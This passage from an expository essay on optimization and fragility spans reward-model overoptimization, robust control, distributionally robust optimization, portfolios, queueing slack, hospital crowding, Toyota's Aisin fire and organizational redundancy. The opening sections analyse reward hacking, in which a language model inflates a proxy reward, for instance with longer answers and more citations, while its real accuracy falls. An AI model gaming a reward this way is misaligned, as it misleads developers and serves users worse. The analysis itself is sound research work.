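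But the true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. It also summarizes a 2025 analysis of choosing among finished answers, in which the true reward could improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning got worse almost from the start. Training made its answers longer and added citations, but lowered its accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a problem that the gold reward can miss and that is closer to HOT than the usual curve is. A robot's overall success rate rose while one specific kind of failure became more common.

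Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min{log M, K}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't support a better choice than the best of those. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves slowly as the number of draws grows. By this formula, using 300,000 comparisons instead of 600 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Once K is well above log M, further optimization doesn't help and may do harm.

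Tests with three sizes of proxy model closely matched the predicted dependence on data, although for the smallest model log M fitted nearly as well as the square root of log M. The preferences again came from a model, not from people, and the team selected among existing answers without training a new model.

Retraining the proxy on fresh judgments also helps less each time. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimization into k rounds, each with a new proxy, adds βd log k to the gain, so going from 10 rounds to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that the benefit shrinks over successive rounds.

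### The tail of the proxy's error

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether limiting KL divergence protects a developer from a flawed proxy. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error.

The result depends on the tail of X. Suppose it follows a power law with a tail exponent of 2, so that one answer in a million has an error of at least 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.08. If it instead gives answers with errors of a million one time in 100,000, the reward rises by as much and the divergence is about 0.00015. So a model can earn a very large proxy reward while staying almost identical to the original and being no more useful. If the tail falls off exponentially, with one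 answer in e^t having an error of at least t, both changes require a divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the true value instead grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty, provided that it has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They also showed that the tail matters when someone selects answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average true value of the selected answers returns to what it was without selection as the threshold rises.

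El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The "catastrophic" case of Kwa and colleagues resembles the weak form, because the model ends up no better than when it started.

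Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and most of the results looked light-tailed. These results don't show that reward models are safe, because errors in practice probably depend on the true value, for example when a proxy favors length. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) aims to formalize the law without assuming that the error is independent of the true value.

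HOT offers one way in which ordinary errors could become heavy-tailed. If an owner's probability estimates are wrong by one percentage point, the added loss depends on where the point belongs. Under the tuned split, moving a point from the road to the hillside adds 0.03 to the expected loss, and moving it to the valley adds 0.12. Since the losses of an optimized design follow a power law, the losses added by equal-sized errors in the probabilities can be heavy-tailed too. This is only an analogy with Kwa and colleagues' theorem, because their heavy tail is over the answers a model can choose from, while this one is over the events that can strike a single design.

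### Where the comparison fails

Claim B, that optimized designs are very sensitive to errors in the planned-for distribution, fits Goodhart's law well. The planned loss is a good guide to the real loss for crude designs, but it becomes a worse guide as the design is optimized. If the error in the distribution is large enough, more optimization makes the real loss worse.

Claim A, that optimized designs have heavy-tailed losses, is not a form of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law requires a proxy that can diverge from the goal, but in the PLR model the designer knows every probability, so the proxy and the goal are the same quantity. An owner who has the probabilities right would leave the firebreaks where they are, even just after a fire in the valley.

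For an owner who wants to avoid bankruptcy, the expected loss is only a proxy, and the heavy tail is a Goodhart effect that Newman, Girvan and Farmer's risk-averse designs correct. But claim A doesn't depend on the owner having the wrong objective. An insurer that covered thousands of separate woods would have good reason to care only about the average. It would choose the same firebreaks, and its losses would have the same heavy tail.

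## Can designing for the worst case remove the fragility?

An owner who distrusts the planned loss can stop minimizing it and choose the design that does best under the worst conditions in some range. Control engineers used this approach for model errors, and operations researchers used it for uncertain probabilities. In the woodland example, this design cuts the largest loss by about two-thirds but raises the planned loss by about a quarter. The owner still has to decide how wide the range should be.

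### H-infinity control

*Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) dates the shift in control theory from optimality to robustness to the mid-1970s, so it had begun before Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG regulators have no guaranteed margins. An LQG regulator minimizes an average, the variance of the deviations when the disturbance is random noise. H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced around 1980, instead minimizes a maximum, the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance of any shape. This factor is called the system's H-infinity norm. If the norm is 2, no disturbance can produce deviations with more than four times its own energy.

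Designing for the worst case seems too pessimistic for ordinary noise, which rarely concentrates at the one frequency where a system responds worst. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, agrees that it "would seem misguided" if the same norm did not also measure the effect of errors in the designer's model. He explains, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything."

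The link between the norm and model errors is the small-gain condition. Suppose the control is really 1 + δ times as strong as in the model. The effect of the error δ travels around the feedback loop and returns multiplied by δT, where T = 1 − S and S is the sensitivity function. If |δT| is below 1 at every frequency, the effect shrinks on each trip and dies out. The system is therefore stable whenever

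|δ| × (peak of |T|) < 1.

The error can vary with frequency and can include a delay, as long as its size stays within this limit. Doyle's LQG example with q and σ both equal to 1 becomes unstable when the control is about 5.6% too strong, so its peak of |T| must be at least 18. A controller with a peak of 2 would tolerate every error smaller than 50%.

Engineers in the 1960s knew that the small-gain condition was sufficient for stability. Later work on robust control showed that it is also necessary if the system must stay stable for the whole set of errors up to a given size. If the product of that size and the peak of |T| reaches 1, some error in the set makes the system unstable. The condition is pessimistic only when the real errors are more limited than the set. With the PID controller, Doyle's example stays stable however much stronger the control becomes, but it fails when the control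 is about a third as strong as the model assumes. The peak of |T| is therefore at least 1.5, so the condition can guarantee stability only for errors of at most 67% in either direction.

An H-infinity controller is still an optimal controller, which by the late 1980s engineers could compute with formulas much like those for LQG, and its optimum also depends on assumptions. For a system that is stable without control, the smallest possible peak of |S| is 1, which the designer can get by switching the controller off. To get a useful controller, designers multiply |S| by a weight at each frequency and minimize the largest product. Suppose Bode's integral has to balance between frequencies 0 and 10. With a weight of 10 below frequency 1 and a weight of 1 above it, the best controller reduces slow disturbances to 0.13 of their size and multiplies faster ones by 1.26. With a weight of 2 below frequency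 1, the figures are 0.54 and 1.07. The guarantee covers any disturbance, but the limit it sets at each frequency depends on the weights the designer chose.

H-infinity control doesn't escape the limits on feedback either, so the X-29 would still have had a peak of at least 1.75.

By 1996 Doyle thought that the distinction between robust and optimal control had effectively disappeared. Fernando Paganini, then a student at Caltech, had shown how to design for typical noise while still planning for the worst error in the model. This lets a designer assume the worst only about things whose probabilities are unknown.

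### Planning for the worst probabilities

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) applies the same idea to the planned-for distribution. The designer picks an ambiguity set 𝒫, a collection of distributions that might be the true one, and chooses the design whose expected loss is smallest under the worst of them. In the PLR model's notation, the problem is

minimize over r: max over p in 𝒫 of Σ pᵢ lᵢ(rᵢ).

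If 𝒫 contains only p̂, this is the HOT problem. If 𝒫 contains every distribution, the worst one puts all the probability on the event with the largest loss, so the designer minimizes the largest loss. In the woodland example, the equal split does this, with a loss of 2 wherever the spark lands. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

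Now suppose the owner trusts the estimates for 90% of the probability and thinks the remaining 10% could fall anywhere. (The statistician Peter Huber used a similar mixture in the 1960s to model contaminated data.) The worst case puts the stray 10% on the strip with the largest loss, so the owner minimizes

0.9 × (planned loss) + 0.1 × (largest loss).

The owner moves firebreaks to the valley until a fire there is no worse than one on the hillside, and then protects the two strips equally. The table shows the result for several sizes of the stray part.

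| Probability that may fall anywhere | Firebreak shares (road, hillside, valley) | Planned loss | Largest loss | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.703, 0.222, 0.074 | 0.82 | 12.49 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.633, 0.200, 0.167 | 0.93 | 4.99 | 1.13 |
| 10% | 0.594, 0.203, 0.203 | 1.01 | 3.92 | 1.30 |
| 30% | 0.480, 0.260, 0.260 | 1.26 | 2.85 | 1.74 |
| 100% | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

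Operations researchers call the increase in planned loss the price of robustness, after the title of a 2004 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. Here the first part of the protection adds little to the planned loss. Allowing for a stray 5% raises the planned loss by 0.11 and cuts the largest loss by 7.5, while raising the allowance from 30% to 100% adds 0.74 to the planned loss and cuts the largest loss by 0.85. The 10% design also does better on both measures than the design that minimizes the average of (1 + l)³, which has a planned loss of 1.06 and a largest loss of 4.81.

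An owner who is unsure of the probabilities need not plan for the worst. One who thinks the stray 10% is equally likely to belong to each strip can average, which gives probabilities of 0.843, 0.114 and 0.042. The ordinary HOT design for those probabilities has a planned loss of 0.89 and a largest loss of 6.1. Planning for the worst makes more sense against an arsonist, or for an owner whom one large fire would bankrupt. Kuhn and colleagues also defend it with evidence that many people dislike unknown odds. For example, people often prefer to bet on a ball from an urn with a known half-and-half mixture than from one with an unknown mixture, even if the unknown odds could be as good or better.

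Designing for the worst case can address the bankrupt owner's risk as well as ignorance of the probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues report a theorem that any "coherent" measure of risk, one that satisfies a few consistency rules, equals the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. An owner who knows the probabilities exactly but gives extra weight to the largest loss would therefore choose the same firebreaks as one who doubts the probabilities and designs for the worst distribution in that set.

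### Which distributions belong in the set?

Much of the research on DRO concerns the shape of the ambiguity set. Three kinds are common, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses all three as building blocks for larger sets.

A moment set contains every distribution with certain averages, such as a given mean and variance. Specifying the set takes little data, but it can include very different distributions. Suppose daily demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If demand follows a bell curve, it will be at least 50 units from the mean about once in 1.7 million days. But demand could also be exactly 100 on 96% of days and 50 or 150 with equal probability on the rest. A designer who uses this set has to prepare for both distributions, even when years of records rule one out.

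A divergence set contains the distributions close to p̂, where closeness depends on the ratios pᵢ/p̂ᵢ. One common measure is the chi-square divergence, which gives the set

Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / p̂ᵢ ≤ ρ.

Guarding against this set amounts to penalizing the variance of the loss. To see why, write pᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 + gᵢ), so that gᵢ is the proportional error in each probability. Under p̂, the average of the errors is zero and their variance is at most ρ. The errors change the expected loss by Σ p̂ᵢ gᵢ lᵢ, which is the covariance between the errors and the losses. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

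worst expected loss ≤ planned loss + √ρ × (standard deviation of the loss).

The two sides are equal if the errors are proportional to each loss's distance from the average and no probability has to be negative. With ρ = 0.04, the worst expected loss of the tuned woodland split is 0.82 + 0.2 × 1.47, or 1.11, which occurs when the chances of a spark are 0.851, 0.123 and 0.026. The split that minimizes the right-hand side has a planned loss of about 0.86 and a largest loss of about 8.2. With many closely spaced events, this penalty would raise the tail exponent from 1 to 2, as squaring the losses did. The rule with a stray 10% is stricter because it gives every event below some probability the same protection, which cuts off the tail.

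Kuhn and colleagues show that most smooth divergences have nearly the same effect when the set is small. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) explains that adding a variance penalty directly can make a tractable optimization problem intractable, while the robust form stays tractable if the original problem was. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) adds that a variance penalty counts unusually good outcomes against a design, while the robust form does not.

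Other divergence sets penalize the tail directly. Suppose up to ten percentage points of probability can move from any strip to any other. The worst move takes them from the road to the valley, and the expected loss of the tuned split becomes

Weighting the average loss in the worst 90% of cases by 0.9 and the largest loss by 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 12.49 = 2.03.

The average over the worst cases is called the conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure in finance. *Tractable Reformulations of Distributionally Robust Two-stage Stochastic Programs with ∞-Wasserstein Distance* (2019) cites a proof by Jiang and Guan that divergence sets lead to this kind of mixture in problems where the designer can make a second decision once the uncertain outcome is known.

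Chi-square sets have a serious weakness with rare events. They only rescale the assumed probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero however large ρ is. An owner with no recorded valley fires would therefore still cut no firebreaks there. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends Wasserstein sets for this situation.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose the hillside is one kilometer from both the road and the valley, which are two kilometers apart. The owner's record puts the chances at 0.91 for the road, 0.09 for the hillside and 0 for the valley, and the owner allows 0.02 units of work. The worst case moves 0.02 of the probability from the hillside to the valley, so the owner gives the valley about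 10% of the firebreaks. If the true chances are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, this design loses 0.84 on average, 3% more than the best possible design. The result depends on the distances, though. If the valley were ten kilometers from the other two places, the same allowance could move at most 0.002 of the probability there.

In tests reported in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), Wasserstein sets also gave more realistic worst cases than sets based on one common divergence. Adversarial training of image classifiers fits this framework too. In that case, all of the probability can move, but each photograph can move only a short distance.

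### Training for the worst group

Group DRO is a simpler version for machine learning. The developer sorts the training examples into groups and minimizes the average loss in the worst group:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of E[L(x, y; θ) in group g].

Suppose 95% of the cow photographs show grass and 5% show a beach. One model recognizes 99% of the cows on grass and 40% of those on a beach, for an overall accuracy of 96%. Another recognizes 95% of each. Ordinary training favors the first model because its overall accuracy is one percentage point higher. Group DRO uses an ambiguity set that contains every mixture of the two groups, so it compares the models on their worse group and favors the second by 55 points.

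The method works less well with large neural networks, which can often fit their training data almost perfectly. When the loss on every training example is close to zero, it is close to zero in every group, and the worst-group objective has nothing left to correct. The failures then show up only on new photographs. So the developer also has to keep the network from fitting the training data too closely, and ordinary training with the same precautions may get some of the same benefit. Someone also has to name the groups in advance, so a model trained on grass and beaches has no particular protection against snow.

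### Portfolios that estimate nothing

Investors have tested a simpler remedy, which is to estimate less. In standard portfolio theory, an investor chooses the mix of assets with the best balance of average return and variance. This requires estimating each asset's average return and variance, and how each pair of assets moves together, which comes to 350 numbers for 25 assets. The equal-weight rule puts the same amount of money in each asset and needs no estimates.

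DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimizing models with equal weights on seven financial datasets. None consistently beat equal weights on returns that it had not used for its estimates. In calculations calibrated to the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues found that the standard method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

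Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. They estimated each portfolio from the previous ten years, held it for a month, subtracted trading costs and estimated again. They measured performance partly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of returns. With ten US industries plus the market as a whole, the standard optimized portfolio would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.55 if the investor had known the returns in advance. Estimated from past data, it achieved 0.06, while the equally weighted portfolio achieved 0.22.

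The same optimized portfolio did worse than equal weights on four of the six collections and better on two, and on one of those two its Sharpe ratio was about twice that of equal weights. Gelmini and Uberti found more strategies that beat equal weights than the earlier study had, which they attribute to more volatile markets. But no strategy won on every collection and every measure.

The results show how much damage estimation error can do, but they don't show that simple rules prevent disasters. An equal-weight portfolio puts the same amount of money in each asset, but some assets can be riskier than others. CXO Advisory, a site that reviews investment research, summarizes a study in which equal-weight portfolios were more exposed to large losses than optimized ones, and suggests that their higher returns were compensation for that risk. The study left out trading costs.

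In the woodland example, equal protection is the best design only when the stray part exceeds about 63%, so an owner who adopts it is in effect assuming that more than half of the planned-for distribution could be wrong. That assumption would be excessive after 100 recorded fires on three strips, but it may not be for 350 numbers estimated from ten years of monthly returns.

### Does the fragility move outside the set?

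An ambiguity set is also an assumption about which disturbances are possible. One objection to DRO is that the designer now plans for a set of distributions instead of one, and the design will still be fragile to whatever that set leaves out.

The mathematics supports part of this objection. The 10% design is also the ordinary HOT design for an owner who believes the chances are 0.81, 0.095 and 0.095. Kuhn and colleagues call such a distribution "least favorable", and under fairly general conditions a robust design is the best response to a distribution of this kind. So the robust owner has still tuned the woods to a single distribution, though a more cautious one.

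The table compares this design with the tuned and equal splits as probability moves from the road to the valley.

| True probabilities (road, hillside, valley) | Tuned split | 10% design | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| 0.80, 0.09, 0.11 | 2.03 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.50, 0.09, 0.41 | 5.64 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 11.56 | 3.89 | 2.00 |

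The 10% design is better than the tuned split once about two percentage points have moved, and better than the equal split until about 31 have. Past that point it is fragile in the sense of claim B, but its loss in the worst row is a third of the tuned split's. For this kind of error, the fragility moves outside the set and also gets smaller.

Other disturbances stay outside the set no matter which probabilities it includes. Even the set of all distributions covers only the three strips, so it leaves out a fourth strip that the owner forgot and a wind strong enough to carry fire over a firebreak. DRO also doesn't make the firebreaks any wider, so a stray tree is as dangerous as before. The defended versions of KataGo had a similar problem with new variants of the ring trick.

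One reply is to use a larger set of distributions, and data can help choose its size. An owner with no valley fires among 100 can't rule out a true chance of 3%, because such a record would turn up about one time in 20. A set large enough to cover such errors will probably contain the true distribution, which makes the worst expected loss over the set a cautious estimate of the real one. As the record grows, the set can shrink. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein set of size zero gives the ordinary average over the data, while a large enough one gives pure worst-case planning. But these statistical guarantees assume that future fires come from the same distribution as past ones, so they don't cover a change in climate, and nobody can calculate from the record how much larger the set should be to allow for one.

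Another option is to adapt the design after the disturbances change. Fradkov and Polyak, in a history of control theory in the Soviet Union, describe adaptation and robustness as rival answers to uncertainty. In the woodland example, the two work better together. If the road and the valley swap probabilities once every hundred fires, an owner using the tuned split has to recut the firebreaks within about 11 fires of each swap to do better than the equal split. With the 10% design, the owner has about 34 fires.

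Adaptation works only if the system survives the disturbance and someone can detect the change in time. A forest owner has whole seasons to recut firebreaks. The X-29's deviations grew too fast for adaptation, so its controller had to be robust before takeoff.

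## What does spare capacity do for an organization?

An organization can adapt to a disturbance only if it has something left to adapt with, such as workers it can spare from their usual jobs, uncommitted money or an idle machine. Organization theorists call such resources slack. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March defined slack as the difference between the resources an organization has and the payments needed to keep its workers, managers, owners and suppliers from leaving. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (1996), Nohria and Gulati define it more simply as whatever an organization has beyond the minimum it needs for a given output.

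Kinds of slack differ in what they can do in an emergency. A spare part can replace only the same part, and spare minutes in a timetable absorb delays but not shortages. An idle worker can help with any job they know. Money can buy almost anything, if the seller can deliver in time. A duplicate unit, such as a second supplier or a backup computer, can take over everything the first one does unless the same event disables both. Bourgeois (1981) complained that researchers usually discussed slack without trying to measure it, and proposed measures based on companies' financial accounts, which show how much cash a company has but not whether its office staff could help on the factory floor.

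### Why the last increments of efficiency are expensive

In the simplest model of a queue, one clerk serves people who arrive at random, and the length of each job also varies at random. Let ρ be the share of the time that the clerk is busy. Over a long period, the number of people present rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back. For these flows to balance, having n + 1 people present must be ρ times as likely as having n. Adding up the possibilities gives an average number of people waiting or in service of

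ρ / (1 − ρ).

| Share of time the clerk is busy | Average number present | Average time to finish a 10-minute job, with waiting | Average number present if demand rises by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 minutes | 1.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 50 minutes | 5.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 100 minutes | 17 |
| 95% | 19 | 200 minutes | 399 |

If a manager raises the share of time the clerk is busy from 80% to 95%, the clerk serves 19% more people, but they wait about four times as long. The clerk can't save an idle hour for a later rush, and at 95% has few idle hours to clear a backlog.

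The last column is a simple case of claim B. Demand 5% above forecast hardly matters to an office running at 80% of capacity, but it makes waits very long at one running at 95%. Slightly more demand would make that office's queue grow without limit, much as delays do when a timetable's buffers are too small. These figures are long-run averages, so a short surge does less harm. The busier office is fragile only because it has so little spare capacity, not because anyone tuned it to particular customers.

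Spare capacity shortens queues more when it is shared. Two clerks with separate queues, each busy 80% of the time, have an average of eight people in total waiting or being served. If they share a single queue, the average falls to 4.4, because a clerk who would have been idle can serve someone who would have been waiting for the other.

### Crowded hospitals

Hospitals typically plan for an average of 85% to 90% of their beds to be full. When more patients arrive, managers ask for overtime, hire temporary nurses and cancel planned operations, and doctors and nurses work harder. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) argued in *Stress on the Ward* that these measures protect patients until hospitals exhaust them. Staff then start cutting corners even with very sick patients, and make more mistakes under stress.

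Kuntz and colleagues studied 82,280 patients in 83 German hospitals, all with one of six dangerous conditions such as stroke or pneumonia. They compared each patient's chance of dying in the first seven days with the highest occupancy the department reached during the stay. The death rate rose steeply above 92.5% occupancy, while crowding had no measurable effect below that level. The 95% confidence interval for this threshold runs from 88.9% to 96.0%. They attributed 78 of the 4,247 deaths to crowding, or one in 55. Among patients who had experienced occupancy above the threshold, they attributed one in seven deaths to crowding.

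Crowding can distort such records because doctors who are short of beds may send healthier patients home, leaving a sicker group behind. Kuntz and colleagues counted everyone sent home as a survivor, which makes their estimate cautious. A second method, which modeled the decision to discharge, gave nearly the same threshold. But the data don't directly measure stress or cut corners, so they support the existence of the threshold better than the explanation for it. A later Swiss study of more than 1.1 million cases, described in the University of Basel's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, also found that mortality sometimes rises before a hospital is full.

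Spare capacity of this kind is expensive. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that 1% more capacity in the German hospitals would save about 22 lives a year and cost 30.4 million euros, or 1.37 million per life. Adding the beds but calling in the extra staff only on days above the threshold would provide the same benefit for 43% less. By the same model, sharing capacity among nearby hospitals would have prevented about a third of the deaths from crowding without any new beds.

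### Is slack mostly waste?

Many economists are suspicious of slack. Michael Jensen argued that when managers have more cash than good projects, they tend to spend the excess on projects that benefit themselves more than the owners. On this view, spare staff and cash mainly protect managers from pressure, and a company benefits when a takeover or heavy debt forces cuts.

Nohria and Gulati tried to reconcile this with the opposite view, that slack lets people experiment. They surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies and found that innovation was highest at a middling level of slack. With too little, departments avoided any project that might fail, and with too much they became complacent and kept bad projects going. Other studies found different patterns. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese technology companies from 1997 to 2005, found that performance was worst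 at a middling level of slack. *Swinging a double edged sword* (2010) found that slack both helped and hindered the growth of firms.

These studies may not contradict one another, because they use different outcomes and different measures of slack. For judging fragility, their bigger shared limitation is that innovation and profit in ordinary years reflect the drawbacks of slack but miss much of its benefit, which comes in rare bad years. Companies scored this way are like the hares in Zhou and colleagues' model, which were scored on the latest spark. Evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic, when French firms with low inventories lost more output than others, bears more directly on fragility, but it covers one kind of slack and one crisis.

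### The Aisin fire

On February 1, 1997, a fire at a factory of the Japanese parts maker Aisin Seiki destroyed the lines that made a small brake valve used in nearly every Toyota. The factory was Toyota's only source of the valve. Toyota ordered its parts just in time, so there was only about two days' stock, according to *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997). By February 4, almost all the plants that assembled Toyotas had closed. Isuzu, which also used Aisin's valves but had five days' stock, kept working, partly because it could switch to models that didn't need them.

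Toyota's plants began to reopen on Thursday, and all of them were back to normal the following Monday. Aisin was still making less than a tenth of the valves in the middle of February. Other firms, 62 of which had agreed to help, made the rest. Most had never made the part, and one was a sewing-machine manufacturer that had never made car parts. They worked from Aisin's drawings on general-purpose machines, which were much slower than the destroyed equipment. Denso, Toyota's largest supplier, freed about 40 machines by sending other work elsewhere. Aisin's advertising and accounting staff helped in its plants. The first usable valves came from a supplier with 320 employees, three days after the fire.

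Nishiguchi and Beaudet put the unavoidable losses at 20 to 30 billion yen. The valves cost between 770 and 1,400 yen each, so ten more days' stock would have cost 250 to 455 million yen, roughly 1% to 2% of those losses. But nobody knew beforehand which factory would burn, and a car has more than 30,000 parts. Toyota's managers thought buffers of every part would be too expensive. None of the firms interviewed planned to give up just-in-time production.

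That argument works for ordinary parts but is weak for this valve. Toyota knew it had a single source for the valve, made on special machines that could take months to replace, so a larger stock would have been cheap protection against a foreseeable event.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet also credit just-in-time production with the recovery, because years of fixing small stoppages quickly had taught the suppliers to solve problems together. This is plausible, but the six firms they interviewed had all taken part in the rescue, and they had no less lean group for comparison. Toyota's network held little stock, but it had versatile machines, trained workers who would do double shifts, high profits, and suppliers who expected to do business with one another for decades. Toyota's direct suppliers started work without any agreement about payment, and Toyota later paid them more than 15 billion yen in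 total.

### Do duplicates make an organization safer?

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), when reformers wanted to remove it from government. He begins with a flight on which the rudder failed and the pilot landed safely by using other parts of the aircraft. He then borrows John von Neumann's result that each added duplicate can cut the chance of failure by a constant factor. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military-purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, considers a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time. Without duplicates, the whole process works only 37% of the time. If two independent units perform each step and either is enough, this rises to 99%.

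Landau also thought that an organization with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk gives the example of rocket launches. The US military was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and learned that this was far too much only when SpaceX, a second supplier, offered launches for under $100 million. In this case duplication exposed waste, which weakens the economists' objection to duplication.

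Toyota's engineers hold nearly the opposite view, that running without stock exposes faults. Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of slack. A stock of parts lets production continue while a machine is going wrong, so nobody has to notice. A second unit doing the same work can help people find faults, because they can compare the two.

The main objection to Landau's arithmetic is that it assumes duplicates fail independently, and the two computers on Ariane 5 did not. A Boeing 747 can fly on one of its four engines, but in 1982 volcanic ash near Jakarta stopped all four engines of one 747, and they restarted only after it had descended out of the cloud. Designers of the time had not imagined such an event, so it was an unplanned disturbance. In a worked example from NASA, the chance that every unit fails is 1 in 39,700 with four units and 1 in 233,200 with eight. If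 failures were independent, the chance with eight would be about 1 in 1.6 billion. Nearly all the risk that remains with eight units must therefore come from events that disable many units at once.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems, such as nuclear plants, will have accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and they have too little slack for anyone to stop a problem before it spreads. Adding safety devices can create more of these interactions.

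*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) applied similar reasoning to guards at nuclear sites. An additional guard may be working for the attackers. Guards may also leave the work to one another, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard alone has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points.

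Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on that assumption by instead letting each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. These rules produce the figures in the table if one successful guard is enough to stop an attack.

| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% of current value (Bunn) | Each loses 5% of current value (Bunn) |
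|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

No published data could settle which column is closest to the truth, and Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage. He also gave reasons why more guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at US power plants had said they would probably run from a real attack because they expected to lose.

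At least one experiment has found shirking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching an automated system checked it less and found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone, so two together did no better than one. When they expected feedback on their own performance, the shirking disappeared and pairs did better. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms and found that only the shared failure made adding guards counterproductive, though shirking wasted resources and made the shared failure worse.

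Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to Perrow by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which run dangerous, complex technology and rarely fail. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* reports their view that duplicate or partly overlapping roles make up for the mistakes individuals inevitably make. These organizations also treat small anomalies as warnings, train constantly and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank.

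The researchers chose these organizations for their good records, so their habits may also be common among organizations that failed. A good record also doesn't prove that disasters are very rare. Like the woodland owner's 100 fires with none in the valley, 30,000 dangerous operations without a disaster are too few to rule out a true rate of one in 10,000. The cases do show that complexity doesn't make frequent accidents inevitable, but they don't refute Perrow.

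### When slack protects better than firebreaks

The owner of the three strips of woodland has so far spent the whole budget on firebreaks, which can't be moved. Suppose the owner can also pay for a fire crew that goes to whichever strip is burning. The crew arrives late, so money spent on it protects that strip only half as well as the same money spent on firebreaks there. In the design with the lowest planned loss, half the budget then goes to the crew and half to firebreaks by the road.

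| Design | Planned loss | Largest loss in the three strips | Average loss if road and valley swap probabilities | Loss from a fire in a forgotten fourth strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned firebreaks | 0.82 | 12.49 | 11.56 | The whole strip |
| Firebreaks that allow for a stray 10% | 1.01 | 3.92 | 3.89 | The whole strip |
| Half crew, half roadside firebreaks | 0.60 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 3.00 |

The crew does better in every column, including the one for ordinary conditions, because the same money protects all three strips. With three strips, a crew lowers the planned loss if it is more than a third as effective as firebreaks. With 100 strips, all worth some protection, that threshold falls to a hundredth. Below the threshold, a crew is insurance, which raises the planned loss but protects against mistakes. The crew is also the only design in the table that protects the strip the owner forgot.

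The suppliers' general-purpose machines gave Toyota spare capacity in an emergency. They were slow, but they could make almost any of the thousands of parts whose supply might have failed. Hospital staff who can move between departments are useful for the same reason.

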